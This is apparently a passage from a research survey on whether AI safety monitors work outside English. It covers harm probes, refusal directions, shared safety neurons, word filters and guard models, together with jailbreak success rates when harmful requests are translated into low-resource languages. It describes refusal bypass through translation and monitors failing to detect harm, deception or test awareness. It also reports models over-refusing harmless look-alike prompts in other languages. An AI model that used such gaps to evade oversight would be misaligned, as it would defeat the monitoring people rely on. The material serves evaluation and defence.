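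Anthropic's researchers do not consider J-lens monitoring sufficient on its own, even in English. They warn that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic and no longer produced telltale words, just as the model can continue a Spanish passage without using the label "Spanish". The lens might also fail to clearly show a plan whose central concept has no single-token name. The researchers could not make sense of some readouts, and they have not measured how common these are. They recommend using the lens, together with other methods, to select transcripts for closer review.

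Nanda also does not expect the J-lens to flag everything important, but thinks almost no existing interpretability technique could do so reliably. Nanda predicts many false positives, caused by errors in the method or by people misinterpreting the words, and thinks the lens is better at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour than at confirming them.

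## Whether probes trained on English recognise harm in other languages

A linear probe avoids the main weakness of a word list because it never converts an activation into tokens. It can respond to a concept whether that concept would decode to "fake", 假 or a string of bytes. But a probe trained only on English examples learns whatever separates harmful English prompts from harmless ones, which may not separate them in other languages.

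### What English examples leave open

For a prompt $x$, a linear (or logistic) probe at layer $k$ gives the probability

$$p_k(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_k^{\top}h_k(x) + b_k\big)$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the activation, usually at the prompt's last token. The probe has weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In a zero-shot test, researchers fit the weights on English prompts alone, then apply them unchanged to another language.

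English training examples rarely determine a probe's weights uniquely. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for 450 English prompts. Each activation has 3,584 numbers. With so many more weights than examples, many different sets of weights can perfectly separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. Some may track harm, while others may track a feature like length, which alone separated harmful from harmless prompts in one of their datasets with an AUC of 0.688.

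English examples also give a probe no reason to ignore language. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part $z_C$ for the content and a part $z_L$ for the language, as in the averaging experiment of Dumas and colleagues. The score before the sigmoid is then

$$w^{\top}z_C + w^{\top}z_L + b$$

In English training data, $z_L$ is the same for every prompt, so the constant $b$ can cancel its contribution. Swahili prompts have a different $z_L$, which shifts all their scores up or down by the same amount because $b$ stays fixed. The probe could still rank harmful Swahili prompts above harmless ones while scoring nearly all of them below the threshold.

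### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

The most pessimistic results come from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026), which tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four African languages. The researchers made literal translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline, and native speakers corrected them. The same speakers then wrote a culturally adapted version of each question, keeping its intent but using phrasing and idioms more natural in their communities.

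Probes trained on English separated safe and unsafe English prompts almost perfectly. In the African languages, their confidence that harmful prompts were unsafe depended heavily on the layer. It was often low for Hausa and Twi, with isolated rises in late layers. It was higher for Amharic in some settings, particularly in Qwen2.5 and Mistral. It was high for Swahili in Llama, where it rose through the later layers, and fairly high in Mistral.

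These are average probabilities for harmful prompts only. A probe that gave high scores to all Swahili text, harmless or not, would also have a high average, so the averages are weak evidence of how useful the probe would be as a monitor.

The researchers also compared directions. For each language $\ell$, they subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of unsafe prompts, and then measured how much of the English difference appeared in the other language:

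$$r^{\ell} = \mu(\text{unsafe}_\ell) - \mu(\text{safe}_\ell), \qquad \text{retained} = \frac{(r^{\text{en}})^{\top} r^{\ell}}{(r^{\text{en}})^{\top} r^{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

They call $r^{\text{en}}$ the English refusal direction, following earlier work in which a direction computed the same way controlled whether a model refused. The table gives the cosine similarity between $r^{\text{en}}$ and the corresponding direction in each African language at layer 16, first for literal and then for adapted questions.

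| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 / 0.07 | −0.15 / −0.14 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
| Hausa | −0.02 / −0.07 | −0.03 / −0.06 | 0.03 / −0.07 |
| Swahili | −0.15 / −0.15 | 0.46 / 0.46 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Twi | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 |

Swahili in Llama retained about 27% of the English direction, and every other combination of language and model retained less than 9%. The retained share is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by their relative length. Dividing the share by the cosine shows that the African-language directions were between 28% and 60% as long as the English one, so most of the loss came from the difference in angle.

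Cultural adaptation made little difference by comparison. It changed the retained share by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the directions for literal and adapted questions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of both results. The harmful questions in the African languages came from Do-Not-Answer, but the harmless prompts came from other collections. Those in Twi came from a set of translated sentences, those in the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions, and those in English from another collection. Each direction therefore mixes harm with differences between collections, and those differences are not the same in English and Twi. This could push the cosines with English towards zero even if the models represented harm in the same way. Literal and adapted questions would also look more alike, because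 both directions subtract the same average of harmless prompts.

Weak language ability is another possible cause. Qwen2.5 often answered Twi questions in French, and several models produced broken Amharic. The researchers argue that the models understand harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal, citing a Swahili reply from Mistral as an example. But their appendix describes that reply as showing only a limited understanding of the question.

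### Refusal directions in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied 14 languages and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that the refusal direction from English also controls refusal in the other languages, that directions from German, Chinese and Thai work about as well, and that the directions are nearly parallel.

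Adding the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B reduced harmful answers to zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where they fell only from 58% to 28%. Harmful and harmless prompts were also harder to tell apart outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50 and the four other languages they report scored between 0.22 and 0.32.

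Most of these languages have far more training data than Twi or Hausa, but the methods also differ. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. Oppong and colleagues kept all of theirs, and their models rarely began a refusal in the African languages. Comparing refusals in English with mostly unrefused prompts in Hausa would tend to show less similarity than comparing refusals in both languages, even in the same model.

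*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the 2025 analysis with Qwen2.5-14B on three more languages. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and had similar effects. The directions from Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own.

| Language | Silhouette score | Layers where its direction best matches English |
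|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 30 (reference) |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | Close match at 30 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | About 20–25 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | About 35–40 |

At layer 30, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, but the two align several layers later. Someone who looked only at layer 30 would wrongly conclude that they had nothing in common. Oppong and colleagues report cosines at a single layer, so they could have missed similar shifts. Ivanova's results come from one model and rely on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

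*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers in a form shared across several languages. A probe for the language of the text was 99.6% accurate at layer 1 but only 40% accurate at layer 11 (chance was 17%). The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction (cosine at most 0.10). In languages where such a model seldom refuses, a probe for harm could therefore catch prompts that a probe for refusal would miss.

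### Safety neurons that languages share

Two related studies looked for small groups of neurons that affect refusal in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (February 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues examined the attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text. For each of seven languages, they identified neurons that mattered on harmful prompts but not on ordinary requests. The neurons that a language had in common with English, which they call shared safety neurons, made up less than 0.3% of the total.

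In *Safety Kernel*, published in October, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched the feedforward blocks instead and did not use English as the reference. For English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali separately, they ranked neurons by how much more strongly each responded to unsafe prompts than to safe ones, and kept the top 5,000. The neurons that appeared in all six sets, the "safety kernel", made up 0.12% of those examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3, that is about a fifth of each language's set, whereas six random sets of that size would share almost no neurons.

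Both groups switched off the shared neurons and measured the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The results below are for MultiJail, a multilingual collection of harmful prompts.

| Study and model | Unchanged model | Random neurons off | Shared neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
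| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |

The first two rows average over languages other than English, and the last two include English. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of their shared neurons as comparable to that of each language's full set, but switching off the full sets raised the rate by more than 30 points. In the October study, the full sets gave 76.8% and 76.4%, only slightly more than the kernel. The random neurons in that study matched the kernel in number and location but not in how strongly they respond to prompts, so some of the effect may come from disturbing unusually active neurons.

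Xie and colleagues also tried the reverse, averaging the kernel's activity during safe refusals in English and Chinese and adding it while the models handled other languages. Harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma 2 9B. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse, changing only the kernel's outputs. In five languages that had not been used to find the kernel (Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian), this reduced harmful answers from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3 and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama.

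These interventions are better evidence of shared mechanisms than cosine similarity is, because they change what the models do. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because neither study tested a probe, and a neuron can help produce a refusal without reliably indicating whether a prompt is harmful. Neither study covered Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to be less safe in languages that shared fewer neurons with English, so the overlap may be smallest in the languages where it would be most useful for monitoring.

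### One model, two languages and conflicting results

The apparent conflict is sharpest in Qwen2.5-7B, because three studies tested it on both Swahili and Amharic. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto concluded that models often represent the harm in prompts they fail to refuse. They computed one harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results for low-resource languages were far above chance.

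Balani and Panda objected that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. The tests usually compare blunt harmful demands with ordinary instructions, which differ in much more than harm. Balani and Panda ran this comparison and then a harder one based on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The harder comparison also included truly harmful counterparts to these requests. In both cases they trained the probe on English only.

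| Language | Easy comparison (AUC) | Hard comparison (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, showed a similar pattern, with 0.767 for Swahili and 0.547 for Amharic in the hard comparison.

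Poor translation could produce the same result, since a small error can erase the difference between killing a process and killing a person. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in Telugu, but a more plausible one for Amharic, which had the worst match. Tokenization explains part of the pattern. Telugu took 8.19 tokens per English word, but Hindi took slightly more than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16) and its AUC fell far less.

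Some of the drop may also come from reading a later layer, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Balani and Panda chose the best layer for English in each comparison, which was layer 13 of 28 for the easy one and layer 23 for the hard one. Later layers tend to be more specific to a language, as the experiments with multilingual concepts showed. Results for the hard comparison at layer 13 would help to separate the two causes.

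The three studies that share a model and two languages most likely disagree because they used different prompts. All three read layers around the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, at least for the easy comparison. Aziz and colleagues used the same two sources in every language, so differences between them in length and tone carried over in translation and could make harm look easier to detect than it was. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless text from different sources in different languages, which could make harm look harder to detect than it was. The harmful prompts also differed, and Do-Not-Answer includes some as mild as a request to prescribe antidepressants.

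The metrics also measure different things. A cosine near zero means that two average differences point in unrelated directions, but a small overlap can still separate prompts if their scores vary little. Suppose harmful and harmless English prompts lie ten standard deviations apart along the English direction, and the spread is the same in other languages. A language that retained 27% of that gap would have an AUC of about 0.97, and one that retained 5% would have about 0.64. The retained shares that Oppong and colleagues report are therefore compatible with anything from a good probe to a nearly useless one.

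The amount of training data in a language still matters after allowing for all this. High-resource languages did well in every comparison, and most of those that did badly had little training data. The model matters too. The cosine for Swahili was 0.46 in Llama but −0.15 in Mistral. Good results in French or Chinese are therefore poor evidence that a probe will work in Amharic.

### Shifted, weakened or absent signals

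When an English-trained probe misses harmful prompts in another language, the right threshold depends on why it misses them. The table uses invented scores with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold, chosen using English data, is 2.

| Case | Average score, harmless / harmful | AUC | Recall / false positives at 2 | After lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 / 4 | 0.998 | 98% / 2% | – |
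| Shifted | −2 / 2 | 0.998 | 50% / under 0.01% | 98% / 2% at 0 |
| Weakened | 0 / 2 | 0.92 | 50% / 2% | 84% / 16% at 1 |
| Absent | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 2% / 2% | 16% / 16% at 1 |

If all scores have shifted, a new threshold restores the English performance. If the direction is present but harmful prompts activate it only weakly, a lower threshold catches more of them but also causes more false alarms. If the direction carries no information about harm in that language, the monitor flags harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate at every threshold. Recall is 50% in both of the first two cases, so distinguishing them requires also testing the monitor on harmless prompts in the same language.

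The results of Aziz and colleagues are closest to the shifted case. Scores fell in low-resource languages, but harmful prompts still tended to score above harmless ones, and one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved the threshold. Adding more of the direction also restored refusal in many cases, so later layers could still use it. Ivanova found similar results in Bashkir and Tajik, where adding the English direction roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, even though harmful and harmless prompts barely separated along each language's own direction.

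Changing the threshold would help less in the hard comparison. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful prompts would also flag about 0.4% of the harmless look-alikes in French, 39% in Swahili and 73% in Amharic. The Amharic figure is close to the 80% expected from flagging prompts at random, but this doesn't show that Qwen2.5 has no representation of harm in Amharic. The signal may be at another layer, as in Bashkir, or along a direction that English examples didn't reveal. Training probes on Amharic prompts at several layers would test this. If they also failed, the cause could be the model or the translations.

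A probe's threshold may fail on new data even when the signal is strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold tuned for Swahili using only easy examples could likewise flag harmless Swahili requests that contain alarming words.

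## How far refusal weakens when the language changes

Studies of probes and refusal directions need a model's activations, which outside researchers can rarely get for commercial models. Anyone can count refusals, and most of the evidence on safety across languages comes from such counts. Researchers send a model the same harmful requests in several languages and report the share that receive a harmful answer, under names such as "attack success rate" or "unsafe rate". These rates show in which languages a monitor will have the most harmful replies to catch, but they reflect several causes at once.

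### Translated requests in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English, and people labelled each one as an on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Among the eight languages with more training data, the answer rate was highest in Bengali, at 13%. The rate in Italian was 0.6%, slightly below the rate in English.

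The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages. That is close to the 84% expected if success in one language had no bearing on success in another, so GPT-4 often answered a request in one language that it had refused in another. In Guarani alone, it answered 16% of requests.

In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, which many later studies use. It contains 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from an Anthropic collection. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, chosen by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource ones between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource ones less than 0.1%.

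| Languages | Unsafe replies, ChatGPT | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

The averages make the trend look smoother than it was. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.25%, so Swahili and Javanese must have averaged about 8%, below the average for the medium-resource languages.

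Both of these models are long out of date. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which tested commercial models from 2024 such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that just translating a harmful request no longer works well. Some small open models still comply far more often in certain languages than in English. Wang and colleagues measured compliance rates of 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba for Llama-3.1-8B, and Ivanova found 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik for Qwen2.5-14B.

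### What one success rate can hide

A model gives a harmful reply only if the translation preserves the request, the model understands it, and the model does not refuse. A single success rate combines all three conditions. In the invented example below, each language has 100 requests and a reported success rate of 20%.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | 80 | 5 | 80 |
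| Understood and answered harmfully | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Not understood, garbled reply | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Mistranslated into a harmless request and answered | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Reported success rate** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Harmful answers among harmful requests understood** | 20% | 80% | 6% |

In Language B, refusal fails almost completely, but the rate looks moderate because the model understands so little. In Language C, refusal works well. The judge sees the original English request beside each reply, and wrongly counted 15 helpful answers to harmless questions as successes.

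In Yong and colleagues' results, Hmong is a real case like Language B. GPT-4 answered only 29% of requests in Hmong, compared with 53% in Zulu. But 67% of the Hmong replies were unclear, often because the model identified the language or translated the request instead of responding to it. Among clear replies, 86% in Hmong and 76% in Zulu were answers, which reverses the order of the two languages. Counting only clear replies is still an imperfect correction, because the requests a model understands may be the simpler ones.

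Measurements of Llama-3.1-8B's safety in Yoruba may depend on how a study counts replies that show poor comprehension. Wang and colleagues found the model far less safe in Yoruba than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found it safer in Yoruba, and attributes this apparent safety to the model's failure to understand the language. The two studies used different prompts, and they may also have counted garbled replies differently. Wang and colleagues had a guard model check for compliance in replies translated back into English. If it counted every reply without a refusal as compliance, misunderstanding would have raised their measured compliance rate, while it lowered the rate in the other study.

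Models can also seem safer than they are when machine translation garbles the requests used to test them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, replacing machine translation with human translators raised jailbreak success rates by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, so bad translation accounted for part of the models' apparent safety in those languages.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) judged the same replies twice, once in the original language and once after translation into English. For Claude Sonnet in Yoruba, the success rate was 41.9% with the first method and 14.3% with the second, a difference of 29 replies across 105 requests. The problem is not confined to low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual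 Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes joint tests by several governments in ten languages, in which automated judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest recent survey covers English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models and counted only the requests to which a model had replied safely in English:

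$$B(L) = \frac{\text{requests with a safe reply in English and an unsafe one in } L}{\text{requests with a safe reply in English}}$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 30 of 100 requests in English and to 40 of them in Hausa, with 28 getting unsafe replies in both languages. The raw rate in Hausa is 40%, but most of those requests also get unsafe replies in English. Of the 70 requests with safe replies in English, 12 get unsafe replies in Hausa, so the bypass rate is 17%.

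Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that translation alone no longer works well, but the two studies used different models, languages and requests. The definition of "unsafe" probably matters too. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), from the data company Welo Data, describes what appears to be the same test, and its 14 categories include medical advice and misinformation. A reply in those categories can be unsafe because it is wrong, even if nobody would expect a refusal. Welo Data also sells multilingual evaluation, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

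If the bypass rate counts only requests that got a safe reply in English, random variation in replies can inflate it. A model that gave unsafe replies at random 20% of the time, whatever the language, would have a bypass rate of 20% even if translation had no effect. Running the English requests a second time would show how much of the bypass rate comes from chance.

Welo Data reported that the odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher in Africa's Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, if 30% of replies were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, 41% to 45% would be unsafe in the African ones. The pattern was broadly similar across models. Word order, the only grammatical feature analyzed, had no meaningful effect.

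Migone warns that this ordering of language families is confounded with degenerate translation. If the translation software produces the most broken text in the families where models reply least safely, we can't tell from the ordering alone whether the language or the translation is responsible. The differences between models are firmer evidence because they remained significant under every control. All ten models received the same translations, so bad translation alone cannot explain why a family is riskier for one model than for another, although some models may cope better with broken text.

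The study gives no stable ranking of the models. Migone calculated the bypass rate in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank although every reply stayed the same. An invented case shows how a change of denominator can do this:

| Requests counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the model itself handled safely in English | 27 of 90 unsafe (30%) | 15 of 60 unsafe (25%) |
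| Those that both models handled safely in English | 10 of 50 unsafe (20%) | 12 of 50 unsafe (24%) |

Model A looks worse in the first row because it handled more of the difficult requests safely in English, which left more requests where translation could make it fail. Comparing bypass rates to choose a model for multilingual safety therefore requires knowing which requests are in each denominator.

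### Separating the causes statistically

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses many students' right and wrong answers to the same questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at once. In this study the students are models, the questions are MultiJail prompts, and a safe reply counts as correct.

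The researchers tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration replied ten times to each of 315 prompts in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies as safe or unsafe. In a sample of 300, its grades matched one human evaluator's 93.2% of the time and another's 96.6% of the time.

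The probability that model $j$ replies safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The four main quantities are these:

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | Model robustness | How reliably the model replies safely in general |
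| $\beta_i$ | Prompt hardness | How difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Language difficulty | Extra difficulty that all prompts share in that language |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Prompt-specific gap | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in that language |

The formula also contains $\delta_{jL}$, which raises or lowers a model's robustness in a particular language, and $\alpha_i$, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

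For example, if a model has a robustness of 1 and a prompt has a hardness of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 2, the probability of a safe reply in English is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. If the model's robustness falls by 0.2 in Javanese and the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty, the probability is $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%. If this prompt also has a gap of 0.46, the median size in the study, the probability falls to 57%.

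The replies alone do not determine these numbers, because adding 0.3 to the difficulty of Javanese and subtracting 0.3 from every Javanese gap would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers used as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, and assumed that most other gaps were close to zero. In simulations resembling their data, up to 27% of the chosen anchors did differ between languages, so the individual gaps are approximate. The model still predicts well on replies left out of the fitting, separating safe from unsafe with an AUC of 0.940, or 0.888 without the prompt-specific gaps. When the researchers left out a whole language, the AUC was 0.875.

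Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. Beyond any general effect of the language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were larger for theft, property crime and weapons than for abstract subjects such as discrimination. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that physical concepts align less well across languages inside models, but they did not examine any activations.

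A gap can also come from the dataset. Native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail and found notable or serious problems in 11% of them. "Hot-wire a car", for instance, had become "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but severe errors were overrepresented among the most extreme gaps. The native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and judged that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals, yet refusing such a prompt still counts as safe.

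### Models that are less safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave their highest share of unsafe replies in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

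Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so these 22 are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. With only one configuration counted for each model, English was worst for six of the 16 models. But on XSafety, a second multilingual collection, English was again worst for 22 of 53 configurations. These included eight GPT configurations for which English had not been worst on MultiJail, and eight fewer Grok configurations than on MultiJail, so the pattern depends on the prompts as well as the developer.

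In the equation, a reversal occurs when switching from English to another language raises a model's robustness by more than it raises the difficulty. Grok's configurations without a reasoning step had unusually low robustness in English, averaging −0.36 compared with 0.92 for all configurations, and were slightly more robust in most other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but suggest that developers may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

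The researchers tested several more mundane explanations. Poor comprehension could have made Grok look safe in Bengali, but only 2.2% of its replies showed that it had failed to understand, and correcting for them changed its unsafe rate by less than one percentage point. When the researchers read 300 pairs of replies, the English ones complied in detail and the low-resource ones briefly refused. When they used another language as the reference in the equation, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. Some refusals may still reflect poor comprehension, because the check counted a refusal as a normal reply and so would pass a model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest.

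Other studies also find that the direction of the gap depends on the model. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), English was the safest of ten languages for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives rates for eight open models on translated harmful prompts, including these four:

| Model | English | Bulgarian | Chinese | Amharic |
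|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Olmo-32B | 4.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 4.3% | 20.6% | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-70B | 11.9% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 5.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss refused almost everything in all four languages. Llama was about twice as likely to give a harmful answer in English as in Bulgarian or Amharic. Apertus seems safer in Amharic than in Bulgarian, but it got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% figure for Amharic therefore comes from the minority of replies that the researchers could score, which are unrepresentative. The amount of training data in each language would not have predicted these results.

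### Failed refusals and what a monitor could still detect

A harmful answer in Swahili does not show whether a probe for harm would have worked, because the model may have represented the harm and still not refused. *Minionese* (2026) therefore separates detecting harm from activating refusal. The item-response study cannot make this distinction because it measures only behaviour. Aziz and colleagues found signs that open models represented harm in requests they did not refuse, but no comparable evidence exists for most of the commercial models in the refusal studies.

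A refusal is equally weak evidence that a monitor would work. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. The model's refusal of unsafe prompts stayed largely stable across languages, but it refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts that merely sound dangerous, 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Balani and Panda found that an English-trained probe on the same model also became worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes in other languages. These results suggest that outside English the model reacts more to alarming words and less to what the request means.

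Refusal rates also cover only harmful requests from users, whereas the word lists described earlier are used mainly to detect deception, hidden aims or test awareness. Even if a model refused every harmful request in Thai, an English list could still miss signs of these.

What the rates do show is how much depends on the monitor. The share of harmful requests that end in an undetected harmful reply is

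$$\text{undetected} = \text{share answered harmfully} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

At GPT-4's 2023 rates, 1,000 harmful requests in English would produce about 10 harmful replies, and a monitor with 90% recall would miss one of them. The same number of requests in Zulu would produce 531 harmful replies, of which the monitor would miss 53, or 265 if its recall in Zulu were only 50%. The share of requests that lead to an undetected harmful reply is the rate of harmful replies multiplied by the monitor's miss rate, so a developer who knows that a model refuses poorly in some language also needs to measure the monitor's recall in that language.

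## How monitors that read text cope with other languages

A monitor's recall in Zulu or Swahili depends partly on how much it relies on particular words. A word filter compares strings, a guard model applies what it learned from labelled examples, and a general language model acting as a judge follows written instructions. Guard models and judges rely less on particular words than filters do, but they still make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

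### Word filters

A filter with only English entries finds nothing in text in another language except shared names, loanwords and accidental matches. Translating the list may not be enough, because the matching rules usually assume English spelling too.

Many filters match only whole words, so that "kill" does not match "skill". Chinese and Thai normally have no spaces between words, so a rule that looks for spaces finds no word boundaries. Swahili attaches prefixes to its verbs, so the root "ua" ("kill") appears inside longer words such as "alimuua" ("he killed him"). A whole-word search for "ua" misses "alimuua" but matches the noun "ua" ("flower"). A search for the letters anywhere catches "alimuua", but also "nunua" ("buy") and "jua" ("sun").

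An English list can also raise false alarms in other languages. An entry for "die" would flag almost any German paragraph, because "die" is one of the German words for "the". The list would also miss the German word "Gift", which means "poison", because nobody would put "gift" on an English list.

### Guard models in many languages

A guard model can recognise a threat however it is spelled, but developers often train it mainly on English examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on a small multilingual guard, points out that such a guard can score well in English and much worse in other languages, even if it understands them, because it was never trained to tell safe text from unsafe text in those languages.

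Most evaluations of guard models report an F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, every family of guards scored highest in English. The best English scores were 98.56 and 97.26 out of 100. The paper calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not carry over to low-resource languages.

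Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared 11 existing guards in *BabelSafe* (2026), using 13 language settings that included Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and both European and Canadian French. They extracted safety rules from 17 regional laws and policy documents, then had language models write test cases in each language, without translation. Each basic request had a harder version with the same intent in more formal, locally specific language. They also trained two guards of their own, called BabelGuard, on a separate part of the data. The table shows results for the larger BabelGuard model and four other guards.

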